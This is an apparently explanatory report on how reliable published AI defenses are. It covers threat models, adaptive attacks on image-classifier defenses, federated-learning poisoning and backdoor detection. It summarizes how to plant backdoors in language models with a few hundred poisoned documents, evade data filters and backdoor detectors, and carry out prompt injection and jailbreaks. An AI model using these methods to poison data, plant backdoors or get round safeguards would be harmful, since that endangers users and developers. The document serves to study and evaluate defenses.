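# How reliable published AI safety defenses are, and what evidence standards would improve them

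## What a defense claims and what counts as breaking it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people attack AI models and how developers can stop them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to the field's vocabulary, counts more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. Many papers propose defenses, which are methods meant to stop a stated kind of attack on an AI model. The guide also describes a recurring pattern in which researchers test a defense against fairly weak attackers and publish it, and then someone else breaks it with a stronger attack. How much to trust a new defense paper depends on what it claims and what evidence could disprove those claims.

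### Five kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers have put black and white stickers on real road signs that a human driver would still recognize, and an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to a category, misread them. In the laboratory, researchers usually alter the picture digitally and only very slightly. If *x* is the original picture, *y* its correct label and *f* the classifier, then *x′* is an adversarial example when D(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, where D measures how different the two pictures are and ε is the largest difference allowed. A typical limit is 8/255, which means no pixel's brightness may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

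Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or changes some of the data the model learns from. For instance, a spammer might slip mislabeled messages into a spam filter's training data so that the filter later lets their ads through.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is present, and poisoning the training data is a common way to plant one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in 250 documents that tied a trigger phrase to gibberish. At every size, the models produced gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text without it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor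 because the test questions do not contain the trigger.

The remaining two attacks target language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do what its developer forbade, for example by presenting a request for weapon-making instructions as research for a novel. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's email might open a stranger's message containing an order to forward private files, and carry it out. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whom the attacker is working against, which is the developer in a jailbreak and the user in a prompt injection.

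### The threat model

No defense stops every conceivable attacker. Someone who can rewrite a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, can make it produce anything. Researchers therefore have to specify which attackers a defense is meant to stop, and this specification is called the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye, et al., 2019) treats the threat model as an integral part of the defense, based on the principle from the philosophy of science that some experiment must be able to contradict a scientific claim. If researchers call a defense "robust" without giving a threat model, either no attack counts against the claim or every attack does, even one by an absurdly powerful attacker.

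Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It helps to split capabilities into what the attacker can interact with and how many resources they can use, which gives four parts.

The attacker's goal may be loose or strict. For example, making a model misread a stop sign in any way is easier than making it read the sign as a speed limit sign. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the model, its training data and the defense. Access is what the attacker can change or observe, such as training documents, inputs, weights or the model's answers. Budget covers the limits on the attack, such as the size of the change to a picture, the number of poisoned documents, the number of queries, computing time and money.

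Researchers use standard terms for common combinations of knowledge and access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate which small change to an input will push the output furthest in the desired direction. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who see probabilities along with the answer from those who see only the answer. The probabilities help an attacker considerably, because they show whether a failed attempt came closer than the one before. A defense that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box attackers with the same goal and budget, but one that holds against black-box attackers may fail against white-box ones.

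A claim with all four parts is specific enough to check. An invented example is that a classifier still labels 60% of test pictures correctly when a white-box attacker, who wants any wrong label and has unlimited computing time, may shift each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255.

Researchers argue most about the attacker's budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues also allow their attackers plenty of computing power, and contrast a defense that falls after a few days on rented processors with a cipher that no existing technology could crack. A company running a public product may still reasonably care about expense, since it deters some attackers. But claiming that a defense is expensive to break is weaker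 than claiming that it can't be broken, and researchers who make the weaker claim should state how much breaking it costs.

### Success rates and what a defense costs

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This figure depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 50% of the test images, with no overlap. An attacker who runs both and keeps whichever works has a success rate of 100%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each image by the most effective attack on it.

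A successful attack on a classifier is easy to recognize, but with a language model someone has to judge whether the answer was actually harmful, and researchers mostly use a second language model for this. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes several ways this distorts results. Many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even when it is harmless, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. Other attacks fool the judge as well as the model, so real successes go unrecorded. A defense that uses the same judge as its output filter will always score perfectly, because it blocks every answer the judge would count as a success.

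An attack success rate also means little without a measure of how much the defense harms ordinary use. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Defenses can lower a classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which researchers call clean accuracy. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels, is one of the more durable defenses, but according to Vassilev and colleagues it usually lowers clean accuracy. Filters can wrongly refuse harmless requests. On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, a filter that wrongly refuses 1% of them turns away 100,000. Carlini and colleagues note that where attacks are rare and a successful one does little damage, any loss on ordinary inputs may be too much.

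### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed before the defense exists, or reused without change. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense being tested. The two can produce very different results.

A developer collects 1,000 known jailbreak prompts, trains a filter on them, and then tests it on the same 1,000 prompts. The filter blocks 990, for an attack success rate of 1%, and the developer reports 99% protection.

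An attacker can send the filter a forbidden request of his own, see the refusal, reword the request and try again. If each rewording has a one-in-twenty chance of getting through and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 40% after ten tries, 92% after fifty and 99.4% after a hundred. Assuming independence favors the defense, because a real attacker can learn from each refusal which wordings come close. The developer's 99% measured how well the same filter catches prompts from its own training set, but attackers can use other prompts.

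A program can do the rewording. It generates candidate inputs, scores the target's response to each, keeps the best and builds new candidates from them. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used such searches, along with human testers, to break twelve published language-model defenses. Most of those defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

An attack described as adaptive may still be static. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers commonly test new defenses with attacks adapted to earlier ones, without asking what would need to change. Those attacks are static against the new defenses. Carlini and colleagues think a defense must survive static attacks, but they consider an evaluation that stops there to be "of very limited utility".

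### Why the attacker gets to know the design

Adaptive testing assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption, though one could object that real attackers often lack this knowledge. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system must not depend on secrecy, apart from the key, and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. This is practical because an army can replace a stolen key quickly, but if the design leaks, everyone who relies on it needs a new one.

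Carlini and colleagues say an AI defense may keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by sending queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random offset added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. They also say that even a black-box threat model should not treat the defense's algorithm as hidden. Similarly, Athalye and colleagues say the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model.

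Keeping a defense's workings secret may still protect users. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, and Rando and colleagues concede that companies have protected users with complicated systems whose workings they do not disclose. But secrecy hinders testers as well as attackers, so outsiders have no good way to find out how much protection these systems provide or how long it would last after a leak.

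### One success refutes, one failure proves little

A robustness claim holds that, for every attack the threat model allows, the success rate stays at or below some figure. A single permitted attack that exceeds the figure refutes the claim. No list of failed attacks can establish it, because an attack nobody has tried may exceed the figure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that this problem is fundamental to computer security generally, since observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure.

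Even a large number of random tests can miss a failure that an attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker searches for inputs that cause a failure instead of picking them at random.

A failed attack is some evidence that a defense is sound, and how much depends on who was attacking. Suppose a reader thinks a new defense is equally likely to be sound or weak. If a careless tester, who would break a weak defense only 20% of the time, tries and fails, then by Bayes' rule the reader's confidence that the defense is sound should rise from 50% to about 56%. If the tester would have broken a weak defense 95% of the time, the same failure should raise it to about 95%. With these invented numbers, a failed attack is nearly worthless as evidence from the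 first tester and quite strong evidence from the second. The skill and effort behind a failed attack therefore matter more than the number of attacks tried.

A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, so the asymmetry does not apply within those limits. The proof does not cover attacks outside them.

Herley's argument also applies to critics of defenses. Refuting the claim "any system without measure X is insecure" would require a system that lacks X and is known to be secure, which nobody can ever observe. The claim that all defenses of some type are hopeless can't be refuted for the same reason. A specific claim with a number and a threat model can be shown to be wrong, so it makes sense to grade defenses one claim at a time.

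### Four grades

Four grades describe how well a defense's original claim has held up under later attacks by people other than its authors. The example is the invented classifier from above, whose authors claim 60% accuracy under attack. Without the defense, its accuracy under the same attack would be 0%.

| Grade | What independent attackers found, within the stated threat model | Accuracy under attack in the example |
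|---|---|---|
| Broken | Little or none of the claimed protection remains | 3% |
| Weakened | Protection falls clearly short of the claim but still beats having no defense | 35% |
| Standing | A serious adaptive attack failed to push the result much below the claim | 58% |
| Untested | Nobody independent has published an adaptive attack | Only the authors' own 60% |

Protection here means what the defense adds to a plain model. If a plain model kept 40% accuracy under attack, and an attack brought the defended model from 60% down to 41%, the defense would count as broken even though 41% is well above zero. Tramèr and colleagues brought most of the defenses they studied down to the level of a baseline model, though they did not aim to drive accuracy to zero. Deciding whether a defense is broken or only weakened takes some judgment, and a defense counts as standing only until somebody finds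 a better attack.

Each grade applies to the claim made in the paper, under the threat model stated there. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense claimed to be robust up to a certain total change across a picture. An attack under a different limit, such as one on the change to any single pixel, may teach researchers something useful, but it does not break the defense, because the claim did not cover it. Where a paper states no threat model, the setting of its own experiments is the fairest substitute.

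This rule favors narrow claims, which can hold for years without protecting anyone. A defense with an ambitious claim counts as broken when that claim fails, even if the method still helps a little. The gap between narrow and ambitious claims is wider for language models. Rando and colleagues observe that jailbreak research has no counterpart to the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, since any text may serve as an attack. A claim that a defense stops jailbreaks, without further conditions, therefore covers every prompt that anyone could write.

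## 2017 to 2020: image-classifier defenses fail against attacks designed for them

Researchers first retested published defenses in bulk on image classifiers. In three papers, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, they ran adaptive attacks on defenses that had looked strong in their authors' own tests. Most of the experiments use three public image collections. MNIST contains 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small color photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories and is much harder.

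### How a gradient attack works

Developers train a classifier by measuring its error with a loss function, *L*(θ, *x*, *y*). The loss is high when a model with weights θ gives the correct label *y* a low score for picture *x*. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows which small change to each weight would reduce the error. A white-box attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the picture, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the error.

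The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeats this many times:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here *x*ₜ is the picture after *t* steps. The attacker computes the gradient, keeps only its sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small step α in that direction. If a pixel now differs from the original by more than the threat model allows, Proj moves it back to the limit. With a step of 2 and a limit of 8, a pixel that starts at brightness 100 and moves upward each time reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. Attackers usually start from a random point within the limit, and if the attack fails they try again from another.

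### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017, several research groups had turned from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) retested ten such detectors from the first seven papers to propose any.

Carlini and Wagner began with an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists and runs a strong attack on the classifier. Even then, six of the ten detectors did much worse than originally reported. One detector, which monitored the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the examples made with simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

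An attacker who knew everything about the detector could evade all ten detectors. For several of them, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single function, with "adversarial" as an extra category, and ran a gradient attack on it. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Hiding a detector's weights didn't prevent evasion, because an attacker can train a copy on different data and attack the copy. For one detector, 98% of the resulting pictures also fooled the original.

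Some of the defenses' apparent success came from quirks in the data. One detector relied on a statistical pattern found in adversarial versions of MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the pattern to the edges of the images, where pixels are almost always black in the originals but slightly brighter after an attack. The pattern disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no black border.

The most resistant detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and rejected any picture on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack failed, and the detector caught 60% of the examples. They then searched for pictures that fooled many of the partly switched-off networks at once, and this worked 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have greatly overestimated the detector. On CIFAR-10, the second attack needed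 changes about five times larger than before, though still too small for a person to see, and this is the only defense Carlini and Wagner describe as "not completely broken".

### Hidden gradients, 2018

A gradient attack fails if the gradient carries no useful information, even when adversarial examples are plentiful. Suppose a developer rounds a classifier's scores to whole numbers. A tiny change to the picture usually leaves every score the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show how to change the picture to cause a mistake. The classifier still makes the same mistakes as before, and an attacker can find them with another method.

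*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found this problem in seven of nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The nine were the accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, although the creators of one, a detection method, said they didn't intend it as a defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented six of the seven completely and one partly. The partly circumvented defense redraws each picture with a generative network before classifying it, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

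Thermometer encoding is an example of a blocked gradient. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, and raising it past 0.7 flips a digit, so the encoding has no usable gradient. The paper that introduced it trained a classifier on examples from a new attack designed for the encoding, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to about 8/255.

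Athalye and colleagues got around the blocked step by approximating it. They ran each picture through the real encoding to see how the classifier responded, but calculated the gradient as if the encoding's sudden jumps were smooth. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for enough steps still produces adversarial examples. Accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding had made the classifier easier to attack.

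The thermometer encoding paper's own results showed that its white-box attack wasn't working properly. That attack cut accuracy only to 80%, while a black-box attack, using adversarial examples made on a different model, cut it to 67%. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one.

Other defenses hid the gradient behind randomness. One resized each ImageNet picture to a random size and added random padding, so a gradient computed for one layout was a poor guide to the next. Its authors tried an attack tuned to a small, fixed set of layouts, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on many more layouts as computationally impossible. But an attacker doesn't need to try every layout. If *t* is a random layout and *f* the classifier, then

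∇𝔼[*f*(*t*(*x*))] = 𝔼[∇*f*(*t*(*x*))]

This means the gradient of the average result equals the average of the gradients, which a modest random sample is enough to estimate well. Athalye and colleagues drew new layouts at each step and followed the average gradient. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted the attack as successful only if the classifier got a picture wrong ten times out of ten.

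Long chains of calculation can also make a gradient unusable by shrinking it almost to zero or making it extremely large. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each picture before classifying it, reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It argued that an attack through the whole system would be too difficult, partly for this reason. Athalye and colleagues replaced the clean-up step's gradient with an approximation and reduced accuracy to 9%.

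### Thirteen defenses, 2020

Researchers responded to these failures by testing their defenses against adaptive attacks more often. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether better testing had produced better defenses, Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen defenses from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. Ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack, but the retest found a stronger attack for every defense. The sample wasn't random, since the defenses were chosen to illustrate different ideas, but they weren't chosen based on whether they failed.

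One of these defenses, *k*-winners-take-all, deliberately destroys the gradient. Each layer of the network keeps its *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output jumps around. The paper introducing the defense reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it was combined with adversarial training and attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255. The tests used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network.

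Tramèr and colleagues first ran the usual attack for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate wildly. Plotting the loss near a test picture showed flat plateaus separated by sudden jumps. The gradient at any point described only that point's plateau, so they averaged over 20,000 randomly shifted versions of the picture to find the overall slope. After 100 steps in the averaged direction, accuracy was 0.16%, whereas the same type of network keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone.

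Retests of other defenses had more varied results. The figures below are all for CIFAR-10. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, except in the ensemble's test, where the limit was 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

| Defense | Idea | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Make the gradient useless | 50.0% | 0.16% |
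| Error-correcting codes | Combine many classifiers that each learn a different task | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Train several networks to make different mistakes | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, on an adversarially trained model | Blend the picture with others and average the answers | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Delete random pixels and reconstruct the picture | About 50% | 32% |
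| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | Use a separate robust detector for each category | 55% | 37% |

"Circumvented" therefore covers very different outcomes. Mixup inference lost nearly all the accuracy it had added to the underlying model, which had 42.5% without it. The attack only weakened the generative version of asymmetrical adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues doubt that anyone could reduce its accuracy much further, because doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point. Its 37% accuracy was still below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results, and those of the remaining one didn't reply.

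Tramèr and colleagues built all their attacks from known techniques, and most were simpler than the attacks in the original defense papers. But no single attack would have worked on every defense, and they conclude that a tester has to study each defense and design an attack for it by hand.

### Adversarial training

In the 2018 retest, Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower the reported accuracy of two defenses, both forms of adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the better-known one. Their method looks for weights that solve

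min over θ of 𝔼[ max over δ ∈ *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

where *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make and the average 𝔼 runs over the pictures and their labels. The inner part is the attacker's problem, which is to find the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the developer's problem, which is to choose weights that keep even this worst-case loss low.

A program uses projected gradient descent to alter each picture in a training batch, then adjusts the model's weights so that the model does better on the altered pictures. It attacks the updated model with each new batch, so the attack adapts as the model improves.

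The strength of the attack used in training matters a great deal. Earlier researchers had often generated training attacks with a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues found that, when the permitted changes were large, networks trained this way learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to a multi-step attack. Network size also matters. Very small networks trained against the multi-step attack gave every picture the same label.

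"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reports results on CIFAR-10 for attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Its larger adversarially trained network labeled 45.8% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack tested. Without an attack, it labeled 87.3% correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training.

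This result held up partly because the method doesn't depend on blocking the gradient. An attacker can follow the gradient, but the model has already trained on what such an attacker would find. Mądry and colleagues also attacked individual pictures from 100,000 random starting points and got very similar final losses, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that gradient attacks come close to the worst permitted change. They also claimed less than many others did. Their model failed on more than half of the pictures under attack, so a retest had less room to lower its accuracy than if they had claimed 80%.

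Cascade adversarial training, the other defense whose claims held up, claimed even less and was much weaker than Mądry and colleagues' method. Its paper reported 16% accuracy in its own test against a strong attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.015, about half the limit Mądry and colleagues used. At that smaller limit, the Mądry method keeps more than 70% accuracy.

Accuracy under attack has since improved, but it is still far below that of ordinary classifiers on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models from 2018 to 2024, using scores from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% accuracy under attack, and the 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at that limit average 53.44%. The ImageNet models average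 46.69% with a limit half as large.

Robust models are still less accurate on unaltered pictures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and found an average accuracy loss of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Training against one kind of change also gives only limited protection against others. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail if an attacker makes large changes to a few.

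### Randomized smoothing

In 2019, randomized smoothing was the only certified defense that researchers had made work on full-size ImageNet images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how large a change to an image it can withstand.

The method turns any classifier into a more robust one by making it vote. It creates many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Let *p*_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, *p*_B the probability for the runner-up, and σ the strength of the noise. No change smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

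*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 1.28. The radius is an ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes to every pixel, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof works because a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies around it. The old and new distributions overlap heavily, so a label that wins easily in one can't get a very low share of the vote in the other. With two categories and a change of size *d*, the winning label's share can't drop below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *d*/σ). For example, if σ is 0.5 and the label wins 90% of the vote, a change of 0.3 leaves it with at least 75%, and it keeps its majority until the change reaches 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about the underlying classifier, so it applies to networks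 of any size.

Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test pictures at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. These radii allow only small changes. At 1.0, an attacker can change 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 brightness values in a 224-by-224 color picture by 8 steps each. Shifting every value by 4/255, the ImageNet limit on RobustBench, amounts to an ℓ₂ distance of about 6, which the guarantee does not cover.

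Smoothing also has practical drawbacks. More noise allows a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognize, and accuracy without an attack fell from 67% at the lowest noise level to 44% at the highest. Certifying a single ImageNet picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. Because the program estimates the probabilities from a sample, a certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A prediction without a certificate needs only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but an attacker may be able to make the system decline to answer by bringing the vote close to a tie.

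*LipNeXt* (2026) develops an alternative to randomized smoothing that gives absolute guarantees. It argues that even a 0.1% error rate is too high for critical security uses, and that thousands of runs per picture take too much computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certifies pictures nearly ten times as fast. But the guarantees remain narrow. One earlier method in its comparison certifies 69.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures when the changes to all pixels total at most half of one pixel's brightness range, and 29.2% when they total at most three times the full range.

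## 2018 to 2026: defenses against poisoning and backdoors

Unlike in the attacks on image classifiers described so far, a poisoning attacker has to act first by releasing the poisoned examples, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Souly and colleagues give this as one reason why publishing poisoning research should help defenders more than attackers. But the advantage shrinks once a defense is public, because an attacker can test poisoned examples against it before releasing them.

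Developers can remove suspicious examples before training, limit the influence of bad examples during training, or search the finished model for a backdoor and try to remove it. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, groups published defenses in much the same way. Each type of defense relies on an assumption about how poisoned data behaves.

### Filtering the training data

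The usual argument for filtering is that examples resembling the honest data will barely change what the model learns, while examples different enough to do harm will stand out. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested this argument on five filters, each of which discards the oddest 5% of examples in every category. Two of the filters measure how far an example lies from its category's average, one in all directions and the other only along the line joining the two categories' averages. The other three measure the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbor, how poorly a preliminary model fits the example, and how far it departs from the broad patterns in the data.

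The attackers could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training set, and they knew the honest data, the test data and the training procedure. To get past the nearest-neighbor filter, they placed the poisoned examples close together so that each had near neighbors. This need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved for two common types of linear classifier that, if the filter's boundary is fixed and has a suitable shape, an attacker can achieve as much with copies of just two poisoned examples inside it as with many different ones.

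Bunching poisoned examples together doesn't get them past the filters that measure distance from an average, because 3% of the data can't move the average much. But the cutoff also stays stable, so the attackers could estimate it and search for the most harmful examples that would pass.

Koh and colleagues raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% by adding about 124 poisoned emails to a training set of 4,137. When they attacked a classifier that labels movie reviews as favorable or unfavorable, its error rate rose from 12% to 29%. They counted an attack as successful only if it did serious damage against all five data filters, each run separately. None of the older attacks they tried got past these filters, so a developer who tested with those attacks alone would have concluded that filtering works.

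The experiments used simple linear classifiers, and few real attackers know the test data. A person reading the poisoned emails might also notice that their word counts don't match any real sentence, but developers use automatic filters when they have too much data to read.

### Averaging in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. The server sends out the current model, each device updates it on its own data and returns the result, and the server combines the results. If the server simply averages them, an attacker who controls a single device can move the shared model anywhere by sending extreme numbers. Researchers therefore proposed other rules for combining the results, meant to work even when attackers control a minority of the devices.

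Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, attacked several of these rules. Trimmed mean handles each weight separately, discarding the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest. Suppose 20 of 100 devices are dishonest and the server discards 20 values at each end. If the dishonest devices all report slightly more than the highest honest value, the server discards all 20 of their values, along with the 20 lowest honest ones. The average of the remaining 60 honest values is too high, even though it includes no dishonest value. These small errors add up over hundreds of rounds.

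Another rule, Krum, selects the one submitted model that lies closest to its neighbors. The attackers submitted 20 nearly identical models, so that each had close neighbors. Koh and colleagues had used the same tactic against the nearest-neighbor filter.

The table gives error rates for a neural network that reads MNIST digits when 20 of 100 devices are dishonest. The adaptive attackers knew the combining rule but saw only the data and models on their own devices. In the static attack, the dishonest devices trained on wrong labels.

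| Combining rule | No attack | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the adaptive attack raised Krum's error rate from 16% to 90%, the same as random guessing. On these tests, Krum counts as broken and the other two rules count as weakened.

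All of these rules came with mathematical guarantees. The guarantees remained correct after the attacks, but they gave little indication of the error rate a user would actually see. Those for trimmed mean and median describe how fast the error shrinks as devices gather more data, but they leave out constant factors, so an error a hundred times larger satisfies the same formula. They also assume a simpler kind of learning problem than training a neural network.

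Fang and colleagues also tried having the server drop submitted models that did badly on a small set of trusted examples. This stopped some versions of the attack on trimmed mean but did little against attacks built for Krum.

### Looking for poison inside the model

A backdoored classifier labels a picture of a truck "bird" if the picture contains the trigger. Its inner layers usually process such a picture differently from a picture of a real bird, because the model is responding to the trigger rather than to feathers or wings. If a developer trains a model on suspect data and plots its inner activity for every picture labeled "bird", the poisoned pictures tend to form a separate cluster. Several defenses find this cluster, delete the pictures in it and retrain the model.

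Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, designed an attack to prevent defenses from separating poisoned pictures from clean ones by the model's internal activity. They trained a second network to tell the two apart from that activity, and penalized the main model whenever the second network succeeded. On CIFAR-10, a defense called spectral signatures cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 1.5%, but left the new one at 97.3%. For activation clustering, another defense of this type, the figures were 1.9% and 96.2%. A third defense, which deletes the parts of the network that respond most to the trigger, could still remove the backdoor, but only by reducing the model's accuracy to 20%, where guessing gives 10%.

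This attacker controlled the training process, which the first two defenses don't allow for because they are meant for developers who train their own models on data they don't trust. Tan and Shokri's result shows that separation isn't inevitable, but it doesn't break those defenses under the rule that an attack must stay within the stated threat model.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, closed this gap with attacks that only poison the training data. Alongside the mislabeled pictures, they added others that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels. A model trained on this mixture has to use the rest of the picture as well as the trigger, so its internal activity is more similar for poisoned and clean pictures. They also made the triggers in the training data fainter and more varied than the one used later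 to activate the backdoor.

Qi and colleagues tested four defenses on CIFAR-10 against six older attacks and two versions of their own attack. One version blends a faint image into the picture, and the other adds small patches. Each attack used 150 mislabeled pictures. Without a defense, the blended version succeeded 76.5% of the time and the patch version 97.5%. In the middle column below, an older attack counts as stopped if its success rate fell below 10% after retraining.

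| Defense | Older attacks stopped | Success rate of the adaptive attacks (blended / patch) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 2 of 6 | 62.0% / 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 1 of 6 | 76.0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 3 of 6 | 78.2% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 6 of 6 | 69.0% / 94.8% |

SPECTRE would have passed any test that used the older attacks, because it found at least 96% of their poisoned pictures while discarding only 0.2% of the clean ones. Against the adaptive attacks, it found 6.9% of the mislabeled pictures in the blended version and none in the patch version. The other three defenses also had trouble with several of the older attacks, at least when so few pictures were poisoned.

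The adaptive attacks also have limits. The blended one succeeds less often than the older attack it builds on, whose success rate reached 89%. Both versions became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabeled pictures to 1,000.

### Removing a backdoor from a finished model

Someone who downloads a model can't filter its training data, but can try to remove a backdoor from the model. Most methods briefly retrain the model on trusted data or delete suspicious parts, and their developers report success when the trigger stops working. In 2024, two groups examined whether the backdoor was still in the model after that point.

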